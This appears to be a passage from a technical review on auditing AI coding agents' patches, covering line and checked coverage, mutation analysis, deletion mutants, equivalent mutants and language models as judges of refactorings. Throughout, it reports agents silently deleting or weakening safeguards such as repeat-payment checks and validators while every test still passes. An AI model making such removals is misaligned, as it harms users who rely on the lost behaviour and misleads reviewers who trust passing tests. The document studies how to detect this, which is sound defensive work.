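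Gaps are much larger in the software that agents run on. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary code that sends requests to the model, interprets its replies and carries out the actions it proposes. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the tests of ten popular open-source agents, concentrating on harness code that depends on the model's output. The study doesn't cover the patches that agents produce, but it reports both coverage and mutation scores for the same code.

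| System | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| Aider | 53.9% | 35.1% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| Average of all ten | 44.3% | 33.6% |

The mutation score was lower than line coverage in all ten systems. On average, 38% of mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% ran during the tests but survived. The tests therefore missed more than four in ten of the mutants they reached, although some of the surviving mutants may have been equivalent to the original program.

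Systems with higher coverage generally had higher mutation scores too, so coverage distinguishes a barely tested system from a well-tested one. It is less informative about systems with similar coverage. OpenClaw and Aider are within three percentage points of each other on line coverage but 18 points apart on mutation score. Part of that difference may arise because Xiong and colleagues used different mutation tools for Python and TypeScript.

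They also sorted a sample of 700 conditions in this code by purpose. The tests exercised every outcome for 38% of the conditions that handle the model's proposed actions, but for only 18% of those that handle error recovery. If an agent deleted error-recovery code from one of these systems, the system's coverage would probably rise.

### Checked coverage

Schuler and Zeller proposed checked coverage to deal with tests that run code without checking it. Their tool starts at each assertion and works backwards through a recording of the run, collecting every statement that influenced the checked value, a set called a dynamic slice.

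checked coverage = statements that influenced a checked result / all statements that could appear in a slice

In the refund function, the first test checks that the answer is 30. Line 6 computes that answer and line 7 returns it. Lines 1 and 3 also affect it, because a different outcome at either would end the function early. The second test expects the error from line 4, which counts under an extended version of the measure that includes expected errors. Checked coverage of the parent version is therefore 5 of 7, or 71%. Line 5 runs, but no checked result depends on the key it stores, so checked coverage marks it as untested along with line 2. Line coverage marks only line 2. Together, lines 2 and 5 provide most of the protection against repeated requests.

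Checked coverage drops sharply when assertions are missing. After Schuler and Zeller removed three quarters of the assertions from their seven suites, it fell by 36% on average, and the mutation score fell by 29%. Checked coverage is less sensitive to weak assertions. The Jaxen parser had a checked coverage of 0%, and a single assertion that the parser's result was not empty would have raised that to 65%.

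Influence is also a looser standard than detection, because a line can affect a value that a test checks even if no test fails when the line is changed or removed. Line 1 of the refund function counts as checked, yet both tests still pass if an agent deletes lines 1 and 2 together. Rahman and colleagues compared the two standards on six projects and found that 19% of the branches that slicing counted as checked could be reversed without a test failing.

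The opposite mistake was more common. Of 8,419 branches, 4,763 made a test fail when reversed even though slicing had not counted them as checked. One cause was code that works by preventing something, as many safeguards do. For example, a command-line library has a check that keeps empty values out of a list. When the check works, nothing enters the list, so the slice has no value to trace back to the check. Some of the other disagreements came from limitations of the slicing tool, which produced no result for three of the eleven projects.

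Checked coverage does not detect removed code. All four lines of the agent's rewrite influence a checked result, so coverage rises from 71% to 100% when the rewrite removes the protection.

### Lines that never run

Low coverage is still informative, because tests can't detect a bug in a line they never run. Batchelder, in *Flaws in coverage measurement*, calls statement coverage "a good measure of what isn't being tested". In the systems that Xiong and colleagues studied, a single run of a coverage tool would have located the code containing 38% of the mutants, without anyone creating a mutant.

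Before using mutants, a reviewer can list the lines of the parent version that no test runs and compare them with the lines the patch deletes. The agent could remove any line on both lists without making a test fail. For the refund function, line 2 is on both lists, which would direct the reviewer to the handling of repeated keys. The comparison would find nothing if the suite included the third test, which runs line 2 but has no assertion.

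## Mutation analysis: how it works and how well mutants stand in for real faults

Mutation analysis changes the code and reruns the tests to expose gaps that coverage misses. The audit's second premise is that a suite that kills the parent version's mutants would also fail when an agent removes a behaviour people rely on. Whether that is true depends on how closely small planted faults resemble the damage that agents do.

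### The procedure

The first step is to choose mutation operators, which are rules for changing code. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali et al., 2014) used four common kinds: replacing a constant, replacing an operator such as plus or "greater than", changing a branch condition, and deleting a statement. A tool applies each rule everywhere it fits, producing a separate mutant for each change.

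The tool then runs the tests on the original program and on every mutant, and records which mutants make a test fail. Some mutants do not compile and drop out. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, lost about a fifth of their 32,002 mutants this way. Someone then sets aside the equivalent mutants, as far as anyone can identify them, and calculates the score:

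mutation score = killed mutants / (valid mutants − equivalent mutants)

A test kills a mutant only if four conditions hold:

1. The test runs the changed code.
2. The change makes the program's state differ, for example in the value of a variable or in which line runs next.
3. The difference spreads to an output.
4. An assertion looks at that output.

A crash can replace the last two conditions, since it makes a test fail without any assertion. Line coverage shows only that the first condition is met.

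### Eight mutants of the refund function

The table shows the results of running the two original tests on eight mutants of the parent version. The last column shows whether the same mutant can be made from the agent's rewrite, which lacks lines 1, 2 and 5.

| Mutant | Result | Reason | Possible in the rewrite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit check in line 3 disabled | Killed | Refunding 150 raises no error | Yes |
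| Line 6 subtracts instead of adding | Killed | Refunding 30 returns −30 | Yes |
| Line 7 returns nothing | Killed | Refunding 30 returns nothing | Yes |
| Repeat check in line 1 disabled | Survives | No test repeats a key | No |
| Line 5 deleted, so the key is never recorded | Survives | No test repeats a key | No |
| "Exceeds" in line 3 becomes "equals or exceeds" | Survives | No test refunds exactly what remains | Yes |
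| "Paid minus refunded" in line 3 becomes "paid plus refunded" | Survives | Both tests start with nothing refunded | Yes |
| Lines 5 and 6 swapped | Equivalent | The order makes no difference | No |

The tests kill three of the seven mutants that are not equivalent, so the score is 43%.

Both tests run the altered line 3 in the "equals or exceeds" mutant, but 30 is below the limit and 150 is above it, so the state never differs and the second condition fails. Deleting line 5 changes the state, because the order no longer contains the key, but the third condition fails because nothing looks up the key again before the test ends. If a test sent the same key twice, the difference would reach the output, where the second call returns 60. If that test had no assertion, the fourth condition would fail and the mutant would still survive.

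Three more tests would kill all four surviving mutants. The first refunds exactly 100 on an order of 100. The second refunds 60 twice under different keys and checks for an error the second time. The third is the repeated-key test suggested under premise 2, which kills the mutants of both line 1 and line 5.

Suppose instead that nobody adds these tests, and someone calculates the score after the agent has finished. Only five of the mutants can be made from the rewritten code, and the tests kill three of them, so the score rises from 43% to 60%, for the same reason that coverage rose. The useful information was available only before the rewrite, when two surviving mutants showed that anyone could disable the repeat check without failing a test. An auditor looking for removed behaviour therefore has to make the mutants from the parent version and read the list of survivors.

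### The two assumptions, applied to agents

Mutation analysis rests on its founders' assumptions that programmers' mistakes are small (the competent programmer hypothesis) and that tests which catch small faults also catch larger ones (the coupling effect). Just and colleagues call a larger fault coupled to a group of small ones if any test that catches the whole group also catches the larger fault.

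The first assumption is doubtful even for code written by people. Gay and Salahirad note that real faults often affect several lines and need complicated repairs. In an audit of an agent's patch, the assumption is that the patch stays close to the parent version except where the task calls for a change. Agents differ widely in this respect. Those that Ebrahimi and colleagues studied often kept the old logic, while some that Wynter studied deleted whole files.

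Closeness in behaviour matters more than closeness in text, and a large change to the text can leave behaviour almost the same. The refund rewrite drops three of seven lines but gives the same answers as the parent version until a key repeats. Typical slips also differ in kind from typical tidy-ups. A programmer who mistypes a condition leaves broken code, which may crash, while an agent can remove a safeguard along with everything that refers to it and leave code that runs without trouble.

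The argument depends mostly on the coupling effect, which would allow one-line mutants to represent large edits. The effect holds for the refund rewrite, where the test that kills the mutant without line 5 also fails on the patch. But suppose the agent keeps the protection and simplifies it by storing only the most recent key instead of the set of keys. Sending 30 twice in a row still returns 30 both times. But if a different refund arrives between the original request and its repeat, the shop pays the repeat too. The two original tests and the three new ones all pass on this version, even though together they kill every killable mutant in the table.

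Coupling between mutants and real faults is more plausible when an agent deletes a safeguard than when it weakens one, because a deletion resembles a mutant of the parent version. New code can contain faults that don't resemble any small change to the old code.

### How many real faults mutants represent

Just and colleagues tested coupling on 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they prepared a faulty and a fixed version that differed only by the fix, and pairs of test suites that differed by one test, which exposed the bug. They then made 230,000 mutants of the fixed versions. They counted a bug as coupled to the mutants if the extra test killed a mutant that the other tests had missed. This setup resembles an audit in which the fixed version is the parent version and the faulty version is a bad patch.

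By this measure, mutants represented 73% of the bugs, partly because of coverage. When the extra test ran code no other test had run, it killed 28 new mutants on average. When it ran no new code, it killed two on average, and in about 40% of cases it killed none.

In an audit, a gap in the tests large enough to let a real bug through may show up as only two surviving mutants among hundreds, which barely changes the score. However, deletion mutants did well in the harder cases, where the extra test ran no new code. Statement deletion was one of the three operators whose mutants most often represented a real bug.

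Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically and compared those that detected a given bug with those that did not. For 182 of 194 bugs, the suites that detected the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran. At least for well-tested Java libraries, then, higher mutation scores tend to go with better bug detection.

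### Whether mutants miss deleted code

Mutants represented none of the remaining 95 bugs. Just and colleagues examined each one by hand and list "code deletion" among the kinds that no obvious operator can represent. "Deletion" here describes the fix. In those seven bugs the faulty version contained extra code, which the developers deleted. An agent that introduced such a bug would be adding code to the parent version, so this category is not evidence that mutants fail to represent missing code, which would be a problem for the audit.

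Several other groups among the 95 are closer to what an agent might remove.

| What was wrong in the faulty version | Bugs | Could a better operator represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A return, break or similar statement was missing | 12 | Yes, by deleting such statements |
| A call left out one of its arguments | 5 | Yes, by dropping arguments |
| A call that processes a value, such as escaping text, was missing | 4 | Yes, by removing the call and keeping the value |
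| Code read a field directly and bypassed the method that prepares it | 2 | Yes, by making the same substitution |
| Code bypassed a shared method or otherwise depended on its context | 4 | No |
| The algorithm was wrong or too simple | 37 | No |

The first group has a technical cause. Deleting a return statement in Java often produces code that does not compile, so tools usually skip such statements. A tool with this limitation would never delete line 2 of the refund function, which is a return statement. Disabling the condition in line 1 has the same effect as deleting line 2, so the audit can still reveal the gap. A skipped mutation will not always have such an equivalent, so whoever runs the audit should check what their tool leaves out.

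One of the four missing calls was a safeguard that would have escaped special characters before a charting library put text into a web page. The usual mutation operators do not remove a call while keeping its argument, but one that does would be easy to write.

The bypassed checks are harder to deal with. In another bug from the charting library, a shared method checked that the data existed before counting categories, but the faulty code counted them directly. Other tests already killed every mutant inside the shared method, so the test that exposed the bug killed no new ones. An agent could cause the same problem by copying the useful line out of a shared method without the check. The check would still exist and have tests, but it would not protect the copied code.

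The usual mutation operators represent many faults caused by missing code, and better operators would represent more. The large group of faults that mutants still cannot represent involves changed algorithms.

Gay and Salahirad applied a stricter standard to 144 bugs from the same five projects. They mutated only the lines changed by each bug's fix, and looked for mutants that made the same tests fail for the same reasons as the bug. About 51% of the bugs had at least one such mutant, and only 10% of the mutants matched a bug this closely. This is compatible with the 73%, because a mutant can lead someone to write a test that catches a bug without imitating that bug exactly.

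The choice of operators also affected these figures. One operator, which swaps a returned value for another variable or constant, produced 58% of all the mutants. None of the 31 operators deletes a whole statement, so no mutant corresponded directly to a bug caused by a missing statement.

Both studies cover bugs that people rather than agents wrote, that someone later noticed and that a developer could reproduce with a test. A silent removal that nobody has noticed yet may be a different sort of fault.

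### Deletion mutants and pseudo-tested methods

A deletion mutant is made by removing a statement, a check or a whole function body, so it is the most direct imitation of a silent removal. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, removed everything a method does. Their tool empties a method that returns nothing, and makes a method that returns a value return a fixed answer instead, such as 0 in one mutant and 1 in another. If the tests run a method but pass on all of these mutants, the method is pseudo-tested.

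Their example is a class that holds a number, initially 0, with one method that adds to the number and another that reports whether it is even. The only test adds 6 and checks that the result is even. It runs every line and branch. If someone empties the adding method, the number stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

Pseudo-tested methods are common. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) analysed 28,808 non-trivial methods that tests ran in 21 Java projects and found that 2,540 of them, or 9%, were pseudo-tested. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. An agent could empty any one of these methods and its patch would still pass every existing test.

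Several methods in Apache Commons Collections exist only to raise an error when a program attempts an operation that a collection does not support. One test called such a method and caught the error, but it also passed if no error occurred. Vera-Pérez and colleagues proposed an extra line that makes the test fail when no error occurs, and the project's developers accepted it.

When the researchers reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, the developers considered only 30 worth more testing. An audit that reports every pseudo-tested method will therefore include many that developers don't consider worth more testing.

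*Extreme mutation testing in practice* (Betka and Wagner, 2021) found a somewhat higher share of pseudo-tested methods, 291 of 2,041 (14%), in a commercial program from the semiconductor industry with more than 11,000 unit tests. Of the 25 that Betka and Wagner examined closely, eight had tests with no assertions, and three had tests that checked some results but overlooked others. The other 14 did something in the background that the tests were never meant to check, such as writing to a log. Whether losing a log matters depends on who reads it, and that information is in neither the code nor the tests.

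### Perfect scores on removable code

Most methods that an agent could empty without failing a test had low mutation scores, as expected, but Vera-Pérez and colleagues found 63 with a score of 100%. Of these, 34 had only one or two mutants, so a perfect score meant little. The other 29 included `load` in jsoup, a library for reading web pages. A standard tool made 69 ordinary mutants of `load`, and the tests killed them all, but only because each mutant crashed the program. Removing the method's whole body causes no crash, and no test fails.

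This is a counterexample to the coupling effect. The tests detect every small fault the tool could plant in the method, but not the loss of the method itself. Such cases are rare, at 63 in 28,808, but they involve the kind of loss the audit is meant to find. In Schuler and Zeller's experiment, test suites stripped of their assertions still killed about half as many mutants as before, which is another reason to distrust kills caused by crashes. An audit should record whether an assertion or a crash killed each mutant, and give crashes much less weight.

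A method in AuthZForce, which decides whether users may access a resource, shows how ordinary mutants can make a safeguard look better tested than it is. The method raises an error if it receives fewer than two inputs. Every test supplies enough inputs, so the check never fires, and no test would fail if it were removed. The tests still killed two of the five mutants the tool made, because those two raised errors.

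The refund function has the same weakness. If the condition in line 1 is always true, the function treats every request as a repeat and returns 0 for the refund of 30, so the first test kills that mutant. Adding it to the eight would raise the score from 43% to 50%, although the tests would be no better and the repeat check would still be unprotected. Mutants that make a safeguard fire too often are easy to kill because ordinary use triggers the safeguard. Testing for silent removal depends instead on mutants that stop a safeguard from firing.

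The audit needs to delete single statements such as line 5, whole conditional blocks such as lines 1 and 2, and complete function bodies. Deleting only function bodies would not be enough. If the refund function's body were replaced with one that returned 0 or 1, the first test would fail, so the function is not pseudo-tested, even though half of it could be deleted without any test failing.

### Mutants written by language models

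No standard mutation operator would produce the version of the refund function that remembers only the latest key, because that version requires coordinated changes to lines 1 and 5 and some idea of what those lines are for. A language model could write it, and the main appeal of using models to make mutants is that they can produce changes like this.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad et al., 2026) compared mutants written by language models with those made by mutmut, a rule-based tool, on short Python functions from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each function had a few basic tests and a much larger hidden set. A mutant succeeded if it passed the basic tests but failed a hidden one, which shows that it was a real fault the basic tests missed. Each model wrote one mutant per function. When shown the basic tests, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded for 88% of the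 HumanEval functions and 79% of the MBPP functions. Without them, it succeeded for 12% and 23%. Of mutmut's mutants, 4% succeeded on HumanEval and 6% on MBPP.

The difference is smaller in absolute numbers. On HumanEval, 126 of mutmut's 2,841 mutants succeeded, as did 144 of Gemini's 164 attempts. On MBPP, mutmut had 195 successes and Gemini had 299. Several of mutmut's successes may also expose the same gap. So Gemini's advantage on HumanEval was mostly that someone would have to run and read far fewer mutants, which still helps when attention is limited.

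The experiment is easier than an audit because the functions are small and self-contained, and because the model received a written statement of what each one should do. An implicit specification isn't written down, so a model would have to infer from the code that a repeated key should not cause a second payment. Current models seem well able to do this for the refund function, but it would be harder where the reason for a safeguard lies in another program.

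*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SMART, a system that aims to make model-written mutants more like real bugs. SMART shows a model similar bugs from other projects and trains it on mutants that matched real bugs. On 1,991 Java bugs, its detection rate was 93%, compared with 58% and 32% for two earlier model-based methods. The detection rate measures how often a test that reveals a real bug also kills at least one mutant. Other tests may kill that mutant too, so this standard is looser than the one behind the 73% in Just and colleagues' study, and the two figures are not comparable.

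Some of the improvement comes from quantity, because the earlier methods often returned far fewer mutants than requested. In one comparison, SMART and the stronger earlier method used the same model and each returned about 23,000 mutants; SMART's rate was 93% and the other method's was 78%. Wang and colleagues did not include a rule-based tool. They also limited each mutant to one line, which excludes the latest-key version of the refund function.

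*Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on real bugs in which GPT-4's mutants improved fault detection by nearly 30% over the best rule-based approach.

Results from a running system are less favourable to models. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) planted faults in OpenStack, the software behind many cloud data centres. They used two models trained on real Python bugs and a tool that applies fixed rules, such as leaving out a call. They then ran the same sequence of operations on each faulty version.

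In the service that manages virtual machines, all three methods planted a fault in each of 20 functions. The two models' faults crashed the service in six and five cases, and the rule-based faults crashed it in one. The rule-based faults caused seven silent failures, in which an operation reported success but left something unusable, while the two models' faults caused two and four. De Rosa and colleagues found that neither approach was generally better.

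Silent failures are the closest match to the faults the audit is meant to find, so the plain rules are useful here in a way these models were not. But the samples are small, and both models are well behind current ones. A current model explicitly told to avoid crashes might do much better.

A rule that disables every condition covers every safeguard written as a condition, even those whose purpose no model would guess. A model may overlook a safeguard, but it can propose plausible rewrites that no rule describes. It therefore makes sense to run the deletion rules first and then ask a model for faulty rewrites of the code the agent is about to change, or for mutants aimed at a single requirement.

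### How far premise 2 holds

The 73% from Just and colleagues probably overstates how well mutants stand in for real faults in an audit. They took a test known to expose a bug and checked whether it also killed a new mutant. An auditor instead starts by writing tests that kill mutants and hopes those tests will also expose unknown faults.

The version that remembers only the latest key shows why the direction matters. A test that uses key A, then key B, then key A again exposes the fault and kills the mutant without line 5. If this test were added to the original two, Just and colleagues' method would count the fault as coupled. But a tester who sees that the mutant survived the original tests is more likely to write a simpler test that sends key A twice in a row, which kills the mutant but misses the fault.

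Chen and colleagues shrank test suites while preserving their mutant kills, and most of the smaller suites still detected the real fault. This is better evidence for the premise because it tests whether suites that kill mutants also detect real faults. It suggests that the choice of tests used to kill the mutants does not usually stop a suite from detecting the fault, though again the bugs were made by people.

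For agents, how well a mutant stands in for a real fault depends mainly on how the behaviour disappears. If the agent deletes the code that provides it, a mutant with the same code deleted behaves almost exactly like the patch in that respect, so a test that kills the mutant through an assertion will nearly always fail on the patch too. This holds regardless of the agent's competence or typical mistakes. It applies to the refund rewrite, and would apply to losses like the 21 deleted validators that Wynter found. This works only if the tool makes the right deletions, including return statements, wrapped calls and whole blocks, and if someone has written tests that kill the surviving mutants before the agent starts.

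Premise 2 is much weaker when an agent replaces a safeguard with a simpler one or bypasses it. The tests that killed the parent version's mutants may detect the loss, but only if they use an input on which the new code behaves incorrectly. Model-written mutants that resemble likely rewrites could improve those odds, but none of these studies tried that on agents' patches. Until someone does, a patch that rewrites a safeguard needs closer review than one that leaves it unchanged, even if every test passes.

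## Equivalent mutants and the limits of deciding whether behaviour changed

A surviving mutant usually points to a missing test, but the mutant that swaps lines 5 and 6 of the refund function is an exception. The order ends up in the same state whether the function stores the key first or adds the amount first, so no test that calls the function and checks the result can kill this mutant. An auditor has to work out whether the test for a surviving mutant is missing or impossible, and no general method can decide which.

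### Why no procedure can always decide

Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same way on every possible input. It is easy to show that the swap preserves behaviour, because lines 5 and 6 change different parts of the order and neither uses what the other changes. Equivalence is much harder to decide for other pairs, and no procedure can decide it for every pair, because such a procedure would also solve a problem known to be unsolvable.

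To see why, take any program P and write two small programs around it:

```
first:    run P, then return 0
second:   run P, then return 1
```

Suppose a program runs any program P and then returns a constant, and a mutation tool replaces that constant with a different one. The original and the mutant return different answers if P finishes, but they are equivalent if P runs forever, because neither returns anything. A procedure that always decided equivalence would therefore also decide whether P finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no procedure can do that for every program, so equivalence is undecidable too.

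This rules out a method that works for every pair, but people and tools can still settle many of them. A practical method must sometimes be wrong, run forever or decline to answer. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that may decline when there is too little evidence, and acknowledges that a finite number of queries and model predictions cannot prove universal equivalence.

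### How common equivalent mutants are

A tool that does not detect an equivalent mutant counts it as a survivor, which lowers the score. With the three extra tests suggested earlier, the refund suite kills all seven mutants that behave differently from the original. A tool that does not detect that the swap is equivalent would report 7 of 8, or 88%, and no further test could raise that. In general, if a share e of the mutants is equivalent and nobody removes them, the score cannot exceed 1 − e.

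Estimates of the share of mutants that are equivalent vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%, which would put the highest possible mutation score between 61% and 96%. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) gives 10% to 15% as the usual figure for rule-based tools.

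Equivalent mutants also waste reviewers' time, and they make up a larger share of the surviving mutants as the tests improve. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 90% of the rest. Reviewers then face 85 survivors that reveal a missing test and 150 that don't. If better tests kill 98%, only 17 of the 167 survivors reveal a missing test. An audit aims for a strong test suite, so its reviewers should expect a high proportion of equivalent mutants among the survivors. Even so, according to industrial reports that Shu and colleagues cite, equivalent mutants are not the main obstacle to adopting mutation testing.

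### Equivalence depends on what is observed

Swapping lines 5 and 6 is harmless only if the function runs to the end. Suppose the shop saves the order after every line, and the server loses power between the two lines while refunding 30. The customer's program gets no reply and sends the request again.

| | Parent version | Lines 5 and 6 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before the power failure | The key, but no refund | The refund of 30, but no key |
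| Response to the second request | Treats it as a repeat and pays nothing | Treats it as new and pays 30 |
| Total the customer receives | 0 | 60 |

Both results are wrong, but they differ, so the two versions are no longer equivalent. Anyone claiming equivalence therefore has to specify which effects count. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) counts returned values, printed output, errors and any other effect visible to code using a program's public functions. Foster and colleagues count any change to the program's internal state, even if it never affects an output.

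The choice of judge can greatly change how many edits are counted as changing behaviour. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) examined 217 edits that an automatic refactoring tool had made to a Python library. An expert who saw only the edited lines and a little context judged that 64 of the edits changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 Thinking, given the same material, flagged those 64 and another 133.

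Many of the extra warnings were about effects that would show up only through code outside the edit. In one case, the tool had moved an expression into a new method, and the model flagged the edit because a subclass (a specialised version of the class) could override that method and change the result. Python does allow this, but nothing in the edit suggested that such a subclass existed.

A mutant can also change behaviour without breaking any requirement. If a mutant changes the wording of the refund function's error message, a test that compares the exact text will kill it. Unless someone relies on the wording, this test protects nothing, and it will raise a false alarm when an agent improves the message. An auditor should therefore leave some mutants alive even though a test could kill them.

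### A faithful rewrite is an equivalent mutant

Like a mutant, an agent's rewrite is a changed copy of the parent version, though the change is usually larger. A rewrite that preserves all of the parent version's behaviour is by definition an equivalent mutant, so deciding whether the agent preserved everything is the same undecidable problem as deciding whether a mutant is equivalent. Most tasks make the problem harder because they require some behaviour to change, and the auditor has to decide whether everything else stayed the same.

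A test can prove that a rewrite changed behaviour by finding one input on which the two versions differ. For the agent's rewrite, sending a refund of 30 twice with the same key is such an input. Passing tests cannot prove that behaviour was preserved unless they try every possible input, which is rarely feasible. A formal proof can cover all inputs, but only for a particular program and a requirement that someone has written down.

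*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) avoids undecidability by using a narrower definition of equivalence. It calls two patches "equivalent modulo tests" if each of the project's tests has the same result on both, which anyone can check by running the tests. This definition suits the paper's purpose, which is to compare rival patches for the same bug. It cannot help an audit find silent removals, because the refund function and its faulty rewrite both pass the two existing tests and so count as equivalent.

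Differential fuzzing looks for changes in behaviour without relying on existing tests. A tool generates many inputs, runs both versions of a program on each and compares the outputs, so nobody has to supply the right answers. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* tried 1,000 or 2,000 inputs per program and found 933 rewrites that changed behaviour. Of these, 202 (22%) had passed all the existing tests. Those 202 were about 6% of all the rewrites analysed, although the models tested are now old.

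Having more tests made little difference. One of the three collections of programs had about 21 tests per problem and another had only three per problem, yet the tests in both missed about 22% of the changes.

Fuzzing can also miss faults. If the tool called the refund function only once per fresh order, it would never find the fault in the agent's rewrite, which appears only when a key repeats. To catch it, someone has to think of generating sequences of calls.

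### Detecting equivalent mutants

The safest method is to compile the original and the mutant into machine code, which often simplifies them, and compare the results. If the machine code is identical, the two programs are equivalent, barring a fault in the compiler. If it differs, they may still be equivalent.

Shu and colleagues compared this compiler method with language models on Java and C mutants. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of its verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of actual cases it finds), and averaged the F1 over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants. The compiler method scored 39% to 51% on Java and 10% on C. These scores understate its value because they counted every pair that failed to compile as an error.

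Small models trained on labelled mutants did best, reaching 87% on Java and 92% on C. The training and test mutants came from the same 37 programs, which may have inflated these scores. GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained for the task, scored 54% on Java and 19% on C. All these models are far behind current ones.

The mistakes are informative all the same. Shu and colleagues sorted 129 of them:

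| What the model got wrong | Errors |
|---|---|
| Operators that change a variable in passing, such as `--x` | 37 |
| Comparisons that partly overlap, such as "equals" and "at least" | 33 |
| A condition that earlier code had already guaranteed | 32 |
| Two calculations that always give the same result | 19 |
| A comparison replaced by its opposite or mirror image | 8 |

Errors about earlier conditions matter most for safeguards. A judge that considers each line in isolation would miss that line 3 makes a second limit check after line 6 redundant. It could also mistake an essential check for a redundant one.

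### Meta's ACH system

Meta's Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH) uses a language model to write mutants about one chosen concern, which for Foster and colleagues was privacy. ACH gives the model a past privacy bug and a class (a unit of code) with its tests, and the model plants a similar bug in the class. If the mutant compiles and survives the tests, ACH prompts the model a second time to judge whether the mutant is equivalent to the original, and a third time to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

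In the last two months of 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 Android classes from seven platforms, including WhatsApp and Instagram. The run produced 9,095 surviving mutants, a quarter of which were textually identical to the original code. ACH classified 4,660 as real faults and generated 571 new tests from them. Of these tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a team judging tests by coverage alone would have discarded them.

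Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent, well above the usual rate for rule-based tools. When the model called a mutant equivalent, it was nearly always right (precision 0.97), but it recognised fewer than half of the equivalent mutants (recall 0.44). Counting its unsure answers as equivalent gave a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47. When ACH first discarded identical code and stripped out added comments, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96.

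Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is due more to the kind of mutants tested than to the model's judgement. Well over half of the equivalent mutants differed from the original only in a comment, and some of these comments described a bug that the code did not contain. The person checking had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381. An agent's rewrite of a safeguard is likely to be harder to judge.

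Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed in organised trials, although they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. They valued tests that covered new code or an awkward special case. Messenger engineers accepted 90% of the tests they reviewed and WhatsApp engineers accepted 56%, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may reflect different team cultures.

ACH showed the engineers only tests that had already killed a mutant, so they never had to review an equivalent one. An audit could do the same, but it would then leave a real gap unreported whenever the model failed to write a test for it. This may have happened often with ACH, which produced 571 tests from 4,660 supposed faults, though some of those faults were probably equivalent mutants.

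### Models as judges of refactorings

A model can also judge directly whether an agent's rewrite preserves behaviour. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied one to five automatic edits to small Python programs. The best of five models, Qwen3-235B, judged equivalence correctly for 99.7% of 4,500 pairs. However, the edits that altered behaviour were crude, such as swapping every plus and minus. Saghatchian and colleagues also kept only those that made a test fail, so the benchmark contains no behaviour changes that its tests miss.

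Some models could detect that behaviour had changed without identifying the cause. Mistral Small judged equivalence correctly for 95% of pairs but identified the responsible edit in only 54% of the cases where behaviour had changed. A reviewer who received its warnings would often look at the wrong part of the code.

Code written independently by different people is harder to compare. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) tested models on solutions to programming contests. The older model o4-mini correctly judged 97% of mechanically edited pairs, but its accuracy on contest solutions in the same language ranged from 80% to 93%. On harder problems it more often accepted a faulty solution as equivalent to a correct one, and its answers varied between identical runs.

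Gheyi and colleagues tested models on real faults from the refactoring tools in Java editors. Most of the 226 faults stopped the program compiling, but 41 changed its behaviour. A model got credit for detecting one of these 41 only if it wrote a test that gave different results on the program before and after refactoring. Anyone can run such a test to confirm that behaviour changed, but a verdict that behaviour was preserved remains unproven.

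GPT-5.4 succeeded on 38 of the 41 cases in its first run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 40. But when Gheyi and colleagues turned off the randomness in GPT-5.4's output, it succeeded on only 24. The programs averaged 11 lines, and the faults had been public for up to two decades, so the models may have seen them in training.

GPT-5.4 also recognised 48 of 50 correct refactorings. On 44 refactorings of large projects, where it was given only the changed lines and a little context, it answered "unknown" for 18 because the answer depended on code outside that excerpt.

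Ugare and Chandra let Claude Opus 4.5 explore the whole project but not run its code. The model correctly predicted whether both patches would produce the same test results for 78% of 170 deliberately difficult pairs. Accuracy rose to 89% when it had to trace each test and cite evidence.

In one pair of patches, both were meant to shorten a year to two digits, and one of them called `format`. This is normally a built-in Python function, but the file defined its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when given a number. The model detected the problem only when it had to trace the call. In about half of its remaining errors, it failed to detect a difference between the patches.

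### What error rate an audit could tolerate

The tolerable error rate depends on how often agents remove something silently. Cuadron and Gupta measured a rate of about 2% per request, which is a rough guide. At that rate, 20 of every 1,000 patches contain a removal and 980 do not. The table applies the judges' measured error rates to those patches.

| Judge and material | Changes caught | Harmless edits flagged | Removals missed per 1,000 patches | False alarms per 1,000 patches |
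|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on short Java programs (Gheyi and colleagues) | 93% | 4% | 1 | 39 |
| Opus 4.5 on difficult pairs of patches (Ugare and Chandra) | 83% | 7% | 3 | 69 |
| gpt-oss-20b on edited lines only (Oliveira and colleagues) | 91% | 19% | 2 | 186 |
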